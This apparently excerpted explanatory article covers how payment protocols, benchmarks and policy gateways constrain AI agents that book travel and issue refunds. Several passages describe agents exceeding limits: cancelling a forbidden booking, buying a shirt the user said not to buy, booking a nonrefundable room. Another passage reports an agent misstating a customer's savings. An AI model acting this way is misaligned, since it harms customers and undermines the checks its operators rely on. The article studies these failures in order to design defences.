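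### One flight, from offer to ticket

According to The Paypers, a news site for the payments industry, the booking went as follows.

1. Booked AI's agent obtained a live offer from a major international airline through Travelport. The offer came over New Distribution Capability, a data standard that airlines already use to send offers to outside sellers.
2. The customer confirmed the flight and the fare in the conversation with the agent.
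3. The agent started the payment through Mastercard Agent Pay, using a token that stood in for the card number. The number itself stayed in Basis Theory's vault, so the agent never saw it.
4. Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's system for recording approvals, linked the customer's approval to the transaction so that the payment could be checked against it.
5. After the payment cleared, Travelport's and the airline's own systems processed the booking and issued the ticket. The airline remained the seller throughout.

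If the details had not matched, the payment would have failed, and any further purchase would have needed a new approval. The protection against a mistaken purchase comes from the fourth step, not from hiding the card number, since a token can pay for the wrong flight as easily as a card can.

This was a single successful booking, reported by the companies that took part. They did not report trying to make an altered payment. The booking shows that the parts can work together on existing airline systems, but not how many mistakes the comparison would catch or how often it would block a correct purchase.

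### Voiding an approval when a detail changes

The general method is to attach the approval to exact details, so that it becomes worthless if any of them changes. Software first reduces the details to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Changing even one character produces a different hash. The customer's device then signs the approval with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. At the moment of payment, the rule is

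```
pay only if   hash(basket now) = hash(basket approved)
        and   the signature is valid
        and   the approval has not expired
```

If the employee approves a trip from Boston to Los Angeles on December 4 for $310 and the agent submits one for December 11, the two baskets have different hashes and the payment stops. The check compares only the hashes, so no program has to interpret the baskets.

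European payment rules have required a narrower version of this, called dynamic linking, since 2019. When a customer authenticates an online payment, the bank or other payment provider must show the amount and the payee. It must also generate an authentication code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The rule protects customers from criminals who try to redirect their payments, but it works equally well against accidental software faults. It doesn't cover the date of a flight, because a bank transferring $310 to an airline doesn't need to know when the customer is travelling.

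| What changes after the approval | Approval tied to amount and payee | Approval tied to the whole basket |
|---|---|---|
| The fare rises from $310 to $330 | Payment stops | Payment stops |
| The money would go to another seller | Payment stops | Payment stops |
| The flight moves to December 11 at the same fare | Payment goes through | Payment stops, if the basket states the date |
| Nothing, but the approved basket already had LAN instead of LAX | Payment goes through | Payment goes through |

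Requiring an exact match also stops some payments the customer would accept. If the fare drops by a dollar between approval and payment, the customer has to approve again. Airfares change often, and AFAR notes that a fare can expire while a slow agent is still working. A company could avoid some of these stops by letting the customer approve a range of prices, but that would give the agent some freedom in what it buys.

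### What Verifiable Intent signs and compares

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and published it in March 2026. The announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), describes it as one record that links the customer's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. The draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* version 0.1 (Mastercard, 2026), defines a chain of signed records. Each record contains the public key that must match the signature on the next.

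| Record | Who signs it | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The provider of the card credential | Email address, last four digits of the card, public key of the customer's device | About 1 year |
| Approval of a final purchase | The customer's device | The final basket and payment details | About 15 minutes |
| Approval of conditions in advance | The customer's device | Limits on the purchase, public key of the agent | 24 hours to 30 days |
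| The agent's own purchase | The agent | The final basket and payment details | About 5 minutes |

A purchase uses either the second record or the last two. When the customer is present and confirms the exact basket, the agent forwards the signed approval and has no authority to change it. The Travelport booking appears to have worked this way. When the customer sets conditions and leaves, the agent chooses the goods and signs the final record itself.

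The seller has to see the basket and the card network has to see the payment, so Verifiable Intent splits the agent's record in two and puts the same hash in both halves. The network can then confirm that a payment belongs to a particular basket without seeing what the basket contains.

Software checks the amount, payee and seller against conditions set in advance. It does not check descriptions such as a product's name, colour or size, which are included only for information. Mastercard gives the example "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". A child's racket bought there for $40 would meet both the price and seller conditions. The customer can prevent this by listing acceptable items, but then someone has to know what those are before the agent starts shopping.

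The comparison also doesn't cover payments made outside a card network, which might include purchases with store credit, like the bikini that Instinct's agent bought.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced a similar system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its secure sign-in standards. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the donation is meant to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. FIDO's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, describes AP2 and Verifiable Intent as complementary. He says AP2 standardizes how people define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardizes how others verify that consent as evidence.

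The current version, 0.2, uses two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the seller and covers what the customer is buying. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and covers the amount, the payee and the card. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the following sequence for a customer who is present:

1. The seller signs the basket, which commits it to those goods at that price.
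2. The agent drafts both mandates, each with a hash of the signed basket.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the customer's wallet app, displays them. The customer approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs.
4. The provider of the card credential checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The seller compares the hash in the checkout mandate with its latest version of the basket.
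6. The seller's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to the same basket, and both the processor and the seller return signed receipts.

AP2's designers assumed that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from manipulating a language model, so they treat every model as a potential attacker. All checks must run in ordinary code, and the trusted surface may not use a language model. These rules also help with accidental errors. If the agent's model wrote the confirmation message, it could mistakenly describe a flight to Los Angeles when the basket contained one to Lansing, and the customer would sign for the wrong flight.

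The signature may come from the customer's own credential, or from the agent's provider after it obtains the customer's consent on its own screen. The second arrangement is easier to set up but gives weaker evidence, because it shows only that the provider recorded an approval, and the provider may be a party to any dispute over a mistaken purchase.

### What a valid signature proves

If the agent misreads LAX as LAN and the employee approves the flight to Lansing, the payment goes through with a valid signature. The signature proves only that the employee's device approved these terms, not that the employee wanted them or even read them. In the experiments on approval prompts, people often agreed to things they had never asked for.

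In AP2, the agent writes the mandates after working out what the user wants, and the specification leaves open how it does this. A mandate can therefore contain a misreading, just as an intent certificate can, even though AP2 presents signed intent as a direct answer to an agent's misinterpretations and invented details. The protocol does give the customer a chance to notice the error, and it guarantees that the order can't change afterwards.

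A mandate does help when the user never asked for a purchase. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three records can be accurate without connecting the charge to the task. The agent could place the order because the user had given it general access to the account weeks earlier. Under AP2, the seller must have a checkout mandate before it completes the sale, so an agent that was only asked to search would have no mandate to present.

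Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, would also keep the user's original words with the structured version the user approved, so that investigators could compare the two and see whether the translation was wrong. In the Lansing case, the original message would show whether the employee typed LAN or the agent introduced it, which the signed basket alone cannot show.

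Without the original message, a signed approval mostly helps the seller. AP2 gives the seller a copy of the checkout mandate partly as evidence for disputes. An employee who approved the Lansing booking by mistake would find the charge harder to contest because of this record.

### A refundable room under 300,000 won

Both systems also let a customer approve conditions and leave the rest to the agent. AP2's examples include buying shoes when the price falls below $100, and buying two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent must first state the task as it understands it, and the customer confirms this. Later, the agent assembles and signs a basket, and the seller's software checks it against the approved limits.

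Version 0.2 defines limits on sellers, specific items, payees, payment methods, the amount of a payment, the total spent over several payments, and how often the agent may pay. It also defines a limit on dates, but this applies to the payment date, not the flight date. It has no limit for "close to the main stage", so the agent would have to turn that phrase into a set of acceptable seats, and its judgement of what counts as close would become part of the mandate.

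A column by the Korean law scholar Park Jeong-in for the news agency Newspim gives a good test for such limits. A customer asks an agent to book a room only if it is fully refundable and costs at most 300,000 won in total. The agent pays 250,000 won for a nonrefundable room.

```
price:       250,000 ≤ 300,000                passes
refundable:  required, room is nonrefundable  fails, if the mandate has this condition
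```

The agent has kept to the budget but broken the condition about refunds. AP2 has a predefined limit for price but none for refunds, so the mandate might contain only the price limit. The booking would then pass the seller's software checks.

If the hotel lists refundable and nonrefundable rates as separate items, the mandate could make up for the missing refund condition by naming only the refundable ones. Developers may also define new kinds of limit, such as a refund condition, but a seller whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, so the condition would block many suitable rooms until most hotels supported it. A seller that is unsure whether it can meet the request can also bring the customer back to confirm the final basket.

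Asking the customer to approve the final basket is the simplest solution, provided the screen shows the refund terms. Park argues that a service should always show the full price and the refund conditions before payment, and should stop if either conflicts with one of the customer's essential requirements. But the customer then has to be available to approve the basket, which defeats the purpose of an agent that waits for a room to become free.

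AP2's documentation claims only that conditions set in advance limit the damage when an agent chooses badly. In Park's example, the customer can lose at most 300,000 won on that booking. This limit holds only if the agent does not use the same approval twice. AP2 therefore forbids an agent from signing a second basket under the same conditions until it has a receipt rejecting the first, and payment companies may also refuse overlapping purchases.

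### Recording the choices nobody approved

The payments publication PYMNTS uses a larger purchase to show how setting a budget differs from giving consent. A customer who asks for a vacation under $3,000 has approved a spending limit, but the agent may then choose the airline, accept a nonrefundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip into several charges without asking again. Often there is no record of which choices the customer approved and which the agent made alone.

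The Legal Context Protocol is an attempt to create that record. It stores the terms the seller offered and the terms the agent accepted. It also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

For the Korean room, such a record would show that the hotel offered a nonrefundable rate and the agent agreed to it. This would help settle who made the mistake but might not prevent it, because a room within the customer's budget might not count as expensive or unfamiliar. A rule that halted any nonrefundable purchase would be better suited to this error, but it would also interrupt customers who chose a cheap nonrefundable fare on purpose, unless they could switch it off for a particular trip.

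### Who bears the loss

Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent determines who pays for a mistake. Both specifications leave dispute resolution out of scope, and AP2 also leaves open how long companies must keep the evidence and how others can obtain it. The record can resolve disputes quickly and fairly, as Fourez expects, only where another rule establishes who is responsible.

Park treats canceling the booking with the hotel and recovering the money from the company that runs the agent as separate claims the customer might have. Either could succeed without the other. For both, Park would start with the authority the customer actually gave and the terms the service displayed before payment.

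A seller can try to settle the first claim through its terms. According to PYMNTS, retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. If the hotel had an enforceable term like this, the booking would stand and the customer could claim only against the agent's operator. The seller has a reasonable argument for such a term, since it received a normal order and could not have known about the refund condition. But the customer may not have known about the seller's term and had no part in the agent's mistake.

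Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that covers errors in automated purchases. Section 10 lets an individual cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with another party's automated system and the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what was delivered, and not have benefited from what was delivered.

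This fits an employee who types LAN on an airline's website that has no confirmation page. It fits the Korean room poorly, even if the same booking took place in the United States, because the customer's own agent, not the customer, made the error and dealt with the hotel's system. A lawyer might argue that the agent belongs to its operator and so counts as another party's system, but the section appears to be about the other side of the sale, and the operator isn't selling the room. If section 10 doesn't apply, the outcome depends on the parties' contract and on other law, such as the ordinary rules on mistake.

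Customers may also not expect that, under the section, a confirmation screen weakens their right to cancel if they miss an error and approve, because the screen gave them a chance to correct it.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, is a template that has legal force only where a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, so the booking would count as the customer's. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

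The customer who asked for a refundable room could probably meet the first half of that test. The second half is harder, because an ordinary booking gives the hotel no hint of the customer's instructions. A mandate might change the legal result. If the order came with a signed mandate that included the refund condition, the hotel could hardly claim that it had no reason to know about it. A mandate that included only the price limit would instead give the hotel grounds to believe that the booking was what the customer wanted.

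The claim against the operator is even less certain. Park describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer they could apply for a reduced fare after the trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia awarded the customer 650.88 Canadian dollars because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal rejected the argument that the customer should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page on the same site.

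In that case the chatbot belonged to the seller and the customer bought the ticket, so the decision doesn't establish what happens when a buyer's agent misreads an instruction. It does suggest that a company can't always make the customer responsible for checking. Park doubts that a general warning that AI can make mistakes is enough, because it doesn't help anyone judge a particular purchase.

New legislation may improve the evidence before it settles who is liable. The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users under delegated authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways of verifying that authority. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a connected chain of evidence from the user's request to the seller and the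 payment service.

### United's ban on booking by agents

Even a valid mandate doesn't oblige a seller to accept the order. United Airlines says it is blocking AI agents from booking flights for customers, according to AFAR. The seller sets this permission rule itself, much as a company sets a static policy for its own agents. The block prevents agents from buying the right tickets from United as well as the wrong ones.

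Such rules may be meant to protect airlines' business as well as prevent errors. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told AFAR that when an agent completes the booking, airlines lose the chance to sell seats and extra services and may lose their direct relationship with the traveller.

Delta and Southwest have a narrower rule that lets approved agents help travellers find or book flights only if the traveller signs in and finishes the checkout with the airline. According to AP2's documentation, an ordinary checkout like this can often replace AP2's mandates when the customer is present. The traveller sees the final basket on the airline's own page, so no language model has to describe it, and the purchase is again the kind that section 10 was written for. Most travellers might not mind the extra step. AFAR cites a survey by the travel research firm Skift in which only 2% of leisure travellers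 were willing to let an autonomous agent book a ticket for them.

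## Which rules belong to the business and which to engineering

Airlines also run their own agents to serve customers who have already booked. These agents must follow the airline's rules on refunds, changes and bags. Business staff usually write the rules in ordinary language, and engineers turn as many as they can into checks. When a customer gets the wrong result, the cause may be a missing rule, a check that doesn't match its rule, or a mistake by the agent. Engineers can fix the last two, but only the business can supply a missing rule.

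### An airline agent with a written policy

A widely used test of this work is τ-bench (tau-bench), which the customer-service software company Sierra introduced in 2024. In each of its 50 airline tasks, the agent receives a policy document and tools for searching flights, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Another model plays the customer, following a hidden script, and each task has an answer key. Wang and colleagues tested the Authorization Closure Graph on Sierra's later version, τ²-bench.

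OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, runs the airline tasks continuously. According to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a program compares the booking database after each conversation with the one the answer key would produce. It also searches the agent's messages for any required text, such as an amount of money.

score = (database matches) × (required text is present)

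Each factor is 1 or 0, so a single wrong booking or figure fails the whole task. These were some of the scores on October 22, 2026:

| Model | Airline tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (highest score) | 80.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% |

The first 50 models on the list are within six percentage points of each other, and many scores vary by two or three points between runs, so the exact ranking means little. The scores also make cautious agents look better than they are, because an agent that does nothing passes when the right response is to refuse.

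In one run, GPT-4o-mini cancelled a basic economy booking that was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance, which the policy forbids, and promised a $208 refund. In another run, it refused the same request. A permission check outside the model would have blocked the cancellation both times.

Some failures come from faults in the test. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks. These include requests that can be read in more than one way and answer keys that contradict the policy, for example by cancelling flights that the policy forbids cancelling. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves those tasks out, and the best agent scored 83.1% on the remaining 26. Sierra has since corrected many tasks in τ³-bench, its latest version of the benchmark.

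### Bags after a downgrade

In task 18, a customer wants to move five bookings from business class to economy and to know how much this saves. According to the answer key, the agent should change the five bookings and tell the customer that the savings are $23,553.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) used the task to test a form of insurance for agents. A company that runs an agent deposits money and promises that the agent will follow certain rules. If the record of the agent's actions proves a violation, the system pays the customer from the deposit. To automate this, the researchers wrote code for every airline rule that a program could check, which gave them 21 checks.

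In one run, an agent downgraded a booking from business class to economy and changed only the cabins. Economy includes fewer free checked bags, so the system's checks expected the extra bags to become paid, and it reported a violation. But the policy has no rule for bags that are already on a booking when its cabin changes. The language models that labelled the runs found no violation, and the answer key also leaves the bags unchanged. This was the only false alarm in the 53 airline and retail runs without a labelled violation.

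An engineer couldn't have settled whether to charge for the bags by reading the policy more carefully. The airline might want to charge because the customer now pays a lower fare, or it might prefer not to surprise customers with a fee. The choice also affects what the agent should tell the customer. If three bags exceed the new allowance and each costs $50, charging for them reduces the saving to $23,403. An agent that charged for the bags and reported this figure would fail both parts of the test.

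Whoever wrote the answer key therefore made a business decision, perhaps without noticing. Engineers at a real airline would do the same whenever they wrote a test for a case the policy doesn't cover.

### From a sentence to a condition

Suppose the engineers instead take the question to the head of customer service, who decides: "Customers who move to a lower cabin keep the free bags already on the booking. Bags they add later follow the new cabin's allowance." The engineers translate this into

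free bags = the larger of (new cabin's allowance) and (free bags at the time of the change)

and any further bags are paid. Before the rule takes effect, both sides go through examples. The business writes down the result it expects without seeing what the code produces. In this illustration, business class includes two free bags and economy includes one.

| Example | Business expects | Code gives |
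|---|---|---|
| A customer with two bags moves to economy | Both free | Both free |
| A customer with one bag moves to economy and adds another | Second bag paid | Second bag paid |
| A customer with two bags moves to economy, removes one and adds it back the next day | Second bag paid | Both free |
| The airline moves a customer with one bag to economy after changing the aircraft, and the customer adds another | Both free | Second bag paid |

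The two mismatches need different repairs. A bag that a customer removes and adds back is a bag added later, so the sentence covers it and the code is wrong. The engineers can fix this themselves. The other mismatch arises because the sentence concerns customers who choose a lower cabin, and nobody considered passengers whom the airline moves to one. The business has to add a rule for them. Until it does, the agent should pass such cases to a person, whose decisions can serve as examples for the new rule.

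A check that translates a rule literally can miss the rule's purpose. In another test, Hua and colleagues used simulated office software with a rule that an agent should change its approach after more than three identical calls. The rule was meant for agents stuck in a loop, but the check counted every repeated request, so it flagged an agent that reread a list of labels while creating labels and tagging messages. In a similar case, an agent reread a document several times around a single edit. Human reviewers considered this a violation, but the language models used to label the runs did not mark it as one. A company needs someone with the authority to settle such disagreements, usually the person who wrote the rule.

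### How Amazon's AgentCore checks a translation

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a product that does part of this work. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's requests before they reach a tool, much like a reference monitor. Security, compliance and operations staff can write the rules in plain English without changing the agent's code. The service converts the rules into Cedar, a programming language for permissions.

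An example from AWS lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500. In simplified form, the resulting rule is

```
permit
  who:     the user "refund-agent"
  action:  process_refund
  when:    amount < 500
```

The service checks the translation in several steps:

1. A language model drafts the rule in Cedar.
2. A program confirms that the tools and parameters in the rule exist.
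3. Another program converts the rule into a mathematical formula. It looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.
4. The results of these checks guide corrections to the draft.
5. The user verifies that the finished rule matches the requirement.

AWS claims that the automatic checks significantly improve accuracy, but gives no figure. The checks can't verify that $500 is the right limit. If the model wrote 5,000 by mistake, the rule would still name a real tool, allow some refunds and block others, so it would pass. A rule that left out refunds of exactly $500 would also pass, even if the manager had meant to include them. Testing refunds of $499, $500 and $501 against results the manager had written down beforehand would catch both errors.

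A company can also try a rule on live traffic. In the log-only mode that AWS describes, the gateway records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. The business owner could review a week of refunds that the rule would have stopped and identify the ones it should have allowed. The rule gives no protection during that week, so this mode is better suited to tightening an existing limit than to a new agent's first refunds.

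When the gateway does enforce its rules, it blocks any call that no rule permits. That default is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped with the bags. A rule on cabin changes would have permitted the downgrade, and the gateway wouldn't block a permitted call over a consequence that nobody mentioned.

Newer features handle more of the translation. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents a version that can import whole policy documents and enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring an identity check before a refund. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a separate feature that uses failed tests to propose changes to the rules, which a person must approve. If engineers wrote all the tests, this feature would adjust the rules to fit the engineers' reading of the policy. The business should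 therefore approve any change that affects what a customer gets.

### Who supplies the numbers for stopping and asking

Even with a complete policy, the agent may be unsure what a customer wants. The rule for clarifying questions applies here too. With *q* as the chance that the action is wrong, *L* as the loss if it is and *c* as the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

*q* × *L* > *c*

With a 2% chance of a $400 loss, the expected loss is 0.02 × $400 = $8. If a question costs $5, counting the customer's time and the delay, the agent should ask.

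Engineering can measure *q* by checking a sample of the agent's past actions. The business has to set *L* and *c*, because they depend on compensation, lost goodwill and how long customers are willing to wait. An engineer who used only the fare for *L* would probably set it too low.

The measurement needs a large sample. If engineers find 2 errors in 100 bookings, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%, which puts the expected loss between $1 and $28. With 40 errors in 2,000 bookings, the range narrows to about 1.4% to 2.7%, or $6 to $11, which is enough to show that a $5 question is worth asking.

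An average can also hide large differences between requests. Suppose the 2% comes from 1,000 requests of two kinds:

| Request | Number | Wrong actions | Expected loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date is clear | 920 | 4 | $1.74 |
| The date fits two days | 80 | 16 | $80 |

Asking all 1,000 customers would cost $5,000 and avoid $8,000 in losses, a gain of $3,000. Asking only the 80 whose dates could mean either of two days would cost $400 and avoid $6,400 in losses. That doubles the gain to $6,000 and spares the other 920 customers the question. Engineering should therefore report error rates for each kind of request that a program can recognise.

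### Imperfect answers, strangers and permanent losses

The calculation assumes that the customer's answer always removes the error. If a share *r* of the errors survives the question, the agent should ask only when

*q* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c*

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, unsafe actions survived 55.0% of the time with a short description and 24.2% with the best prompt. If errors survived at the same rates, the $8 benefit of asking would fall to $3.60 and $6.06, respectively. At $5 a question, only the best prompt would be worth sending. The experiment used attacks, so the figures are only an illustration, but they show that a question's wording can determine whether it is worth asking. The formula also leaves out the chance that a hurried customer changes a correct booking to a wrong one.

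A company will naturally base *L* on losses to itself and its customers. In the gym case, a stranger bore the loss, and neither the user nor the agent's maker had a commercial reason to count it. The company can add such losses to *L*, but it is often simpler to forbid the agent to change anything that belongs to someone else.

The expected-loss formula handles irreversible acts badly because it can give a rare disaster the same weight as a frequent small loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying records worth $50,000 has an expected loss of $5, the same as a 10% chance of losing $50. The company can absorb many $50 losses, but it may have only one set of records. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, therefore includes irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments, among those that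 may need human approval. For an airline's agent, that would cover every refund, so the airline would need to set an amount below which the agent can act alone.

The framework includes a case study of Dayos, a business automation company in Singapore, which drew such lines by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

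| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Propose an action and carry it out once the user confirms |
| 30% | Corrections to connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to live software | Nothing |

A reviewer also audits a sample of the first group every two weeks. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos chose the right boundaries between groups. It treats access requests as fully reversible, which is questionable because an administrator can withdraw access but can't make someone forget a document they have already read. Engineers know whether a system can undo a change, but someone who knows the business has to judge whether people can undo its consequences.

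### A division of duties

The airline could divide the work as follows.

| Duty | Business owner | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Decides what the agent may do, for whom and up to what amount | Points out limits that the tools can't enforce and cases that the policy doesn't cover |
| Thresholds for asking | Sets the loss from a mistake, the cost of a delay and the actions that always need approval | Calculates the thresholds from measured error rates |
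| Enforcement | Writes the expected results for examples | Writes the conditions, runs them outside the model and tries to get forbidden calls past them |
| Error measurement | Decides whether doubtful cases count as errors | Checks samples and reports rates for each kind of request |
| Logs | Decides who may read them and how long to keep them | Records calls, approvals and the version of each rule |
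| Changes | Approves changes that affect what customers get | Repeats the examples after any change to a rule, a tool or the model |
| Incidents | Contacts and compensates customers, and fills gaps in the policy | Stops the agent, reconstructs what happened and repairs the fault |

The logs need attention before launch, because engineers can't recover information that the system never recorded. In τ³-bench, customers normally give approval in the conversation, where a program can't reliably recognise it. Hua and colleagues added a tool that the agent uses to request permission, and the system stores the exact call the customer approved. With this change, their system found a violation in 62.6% of the runs that contained one, up from 16.3%, for one model, and in 57.6%, up from 19.2%, for another. Language models decided which runs contained violations, and they agreed with human reviewers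 on 27 of 30 sampled runs.

IMDA divides the work in a similar way, and also distinguishes erroneous actions, such as making an appointment for the wrong date, from unauthorised ones. In its illustration, a company's leaders define the permitted uses of agents, the limits on their access to data and the process for escalating problems. Product teams set detailed requirements, then build, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams define minimum safeguards, and users report faults. IMDA's product teams include product managers as well as engineers, so some of the boundary between business and engineering falls within a single team. This can work well if everyone knows which member makes each decision.

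In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore names a "use case owner" who remains accountable for the responsible use of an agent that drafts internal reports. A separate group builds the agent and handles changes to the model, while a risk team advises on access and other controls. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, is more general. It recommends that organisations document who is responsible for managing AI risks, but lets them decide how to assign that responsibility.

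### The case for a single team

A reasonable objection to dividing the work is that it creates gaps. The business may assume that engineering will notice a missing rule, while engineering assumes that the business left it out on purpose. A single team could settle the question quickly. Hua and colleagues make a related argument when they recommend designing an agent together with its policies, because the people who build it know best what information the checks will need. Their results with recorded approvals support this.

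The objection is strongest when a security team handles permission checks and a product team handles interpretation checks. When a permission check blocks the $450 ticket to Lansing, the security team sees a price limit that worked. The product team may see only the $310 ticket to Lansing that the agent buys next. A team responsible for both checks could connect the refusal to the agent's mistake about the city and make the agent confirm the destination before it tries again.

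One engineering team should therefore build and run both controls, but it shouldn't also decide what the company permits and what counts as a correct result. The same developers wrote τ-bench's airline policy and its answer keys, and some keys still contradicted the policy. Sierra credits the benchmark's users with many of the corrections. If the person who interprets a rule also writes its test, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. In a company too small for separate teams, a colleague from customer service could write the expected results for 20 examples in an afternoon.

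### What the company owes the customer

Customers don't have to work out which team made a mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 case about the reduced fare for a bereaved customer, the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company would be unwise to expect more success by blaming its engineers or software supplier.

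The chatbot in that case only gave wrong information. It made no booking and issued no refund, so a check on tool calls would not have caught the error. OpenRouter describes a run of task 18 with the same problem. GPT-4o-mini changed all five bookings correctly but told the customer they had saved $14,965, which was $8,588 too little. Hua and colleagues found that such errors are also hard to detect afterwards. In 81 of the runs where their system missed a violation, catching it would have required working out whether the agent's statements to the customer were based on anything the customer or the tools had supplied.

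The airline can prevent some of these errors by not letting the model write the wording itself. The business could approve a fixed text for each fare rule, and engineering could have the booking system calculate the saving and insert it into the message. For everything else the agent tells customers, the airline has to check samples of conversations, and the business owner has to decide which misstatements the airline will honour.

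The airline may not be able to pass the cost on to its supplier. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 limit each provider's liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. IMDA advises companies to clarify in their contracts who is responsible for what, and to reconsider using an agent if the remaining gaps leave more risk than they are willing to accept. The business owner has to make that decision, using the error rates engineering has measured.
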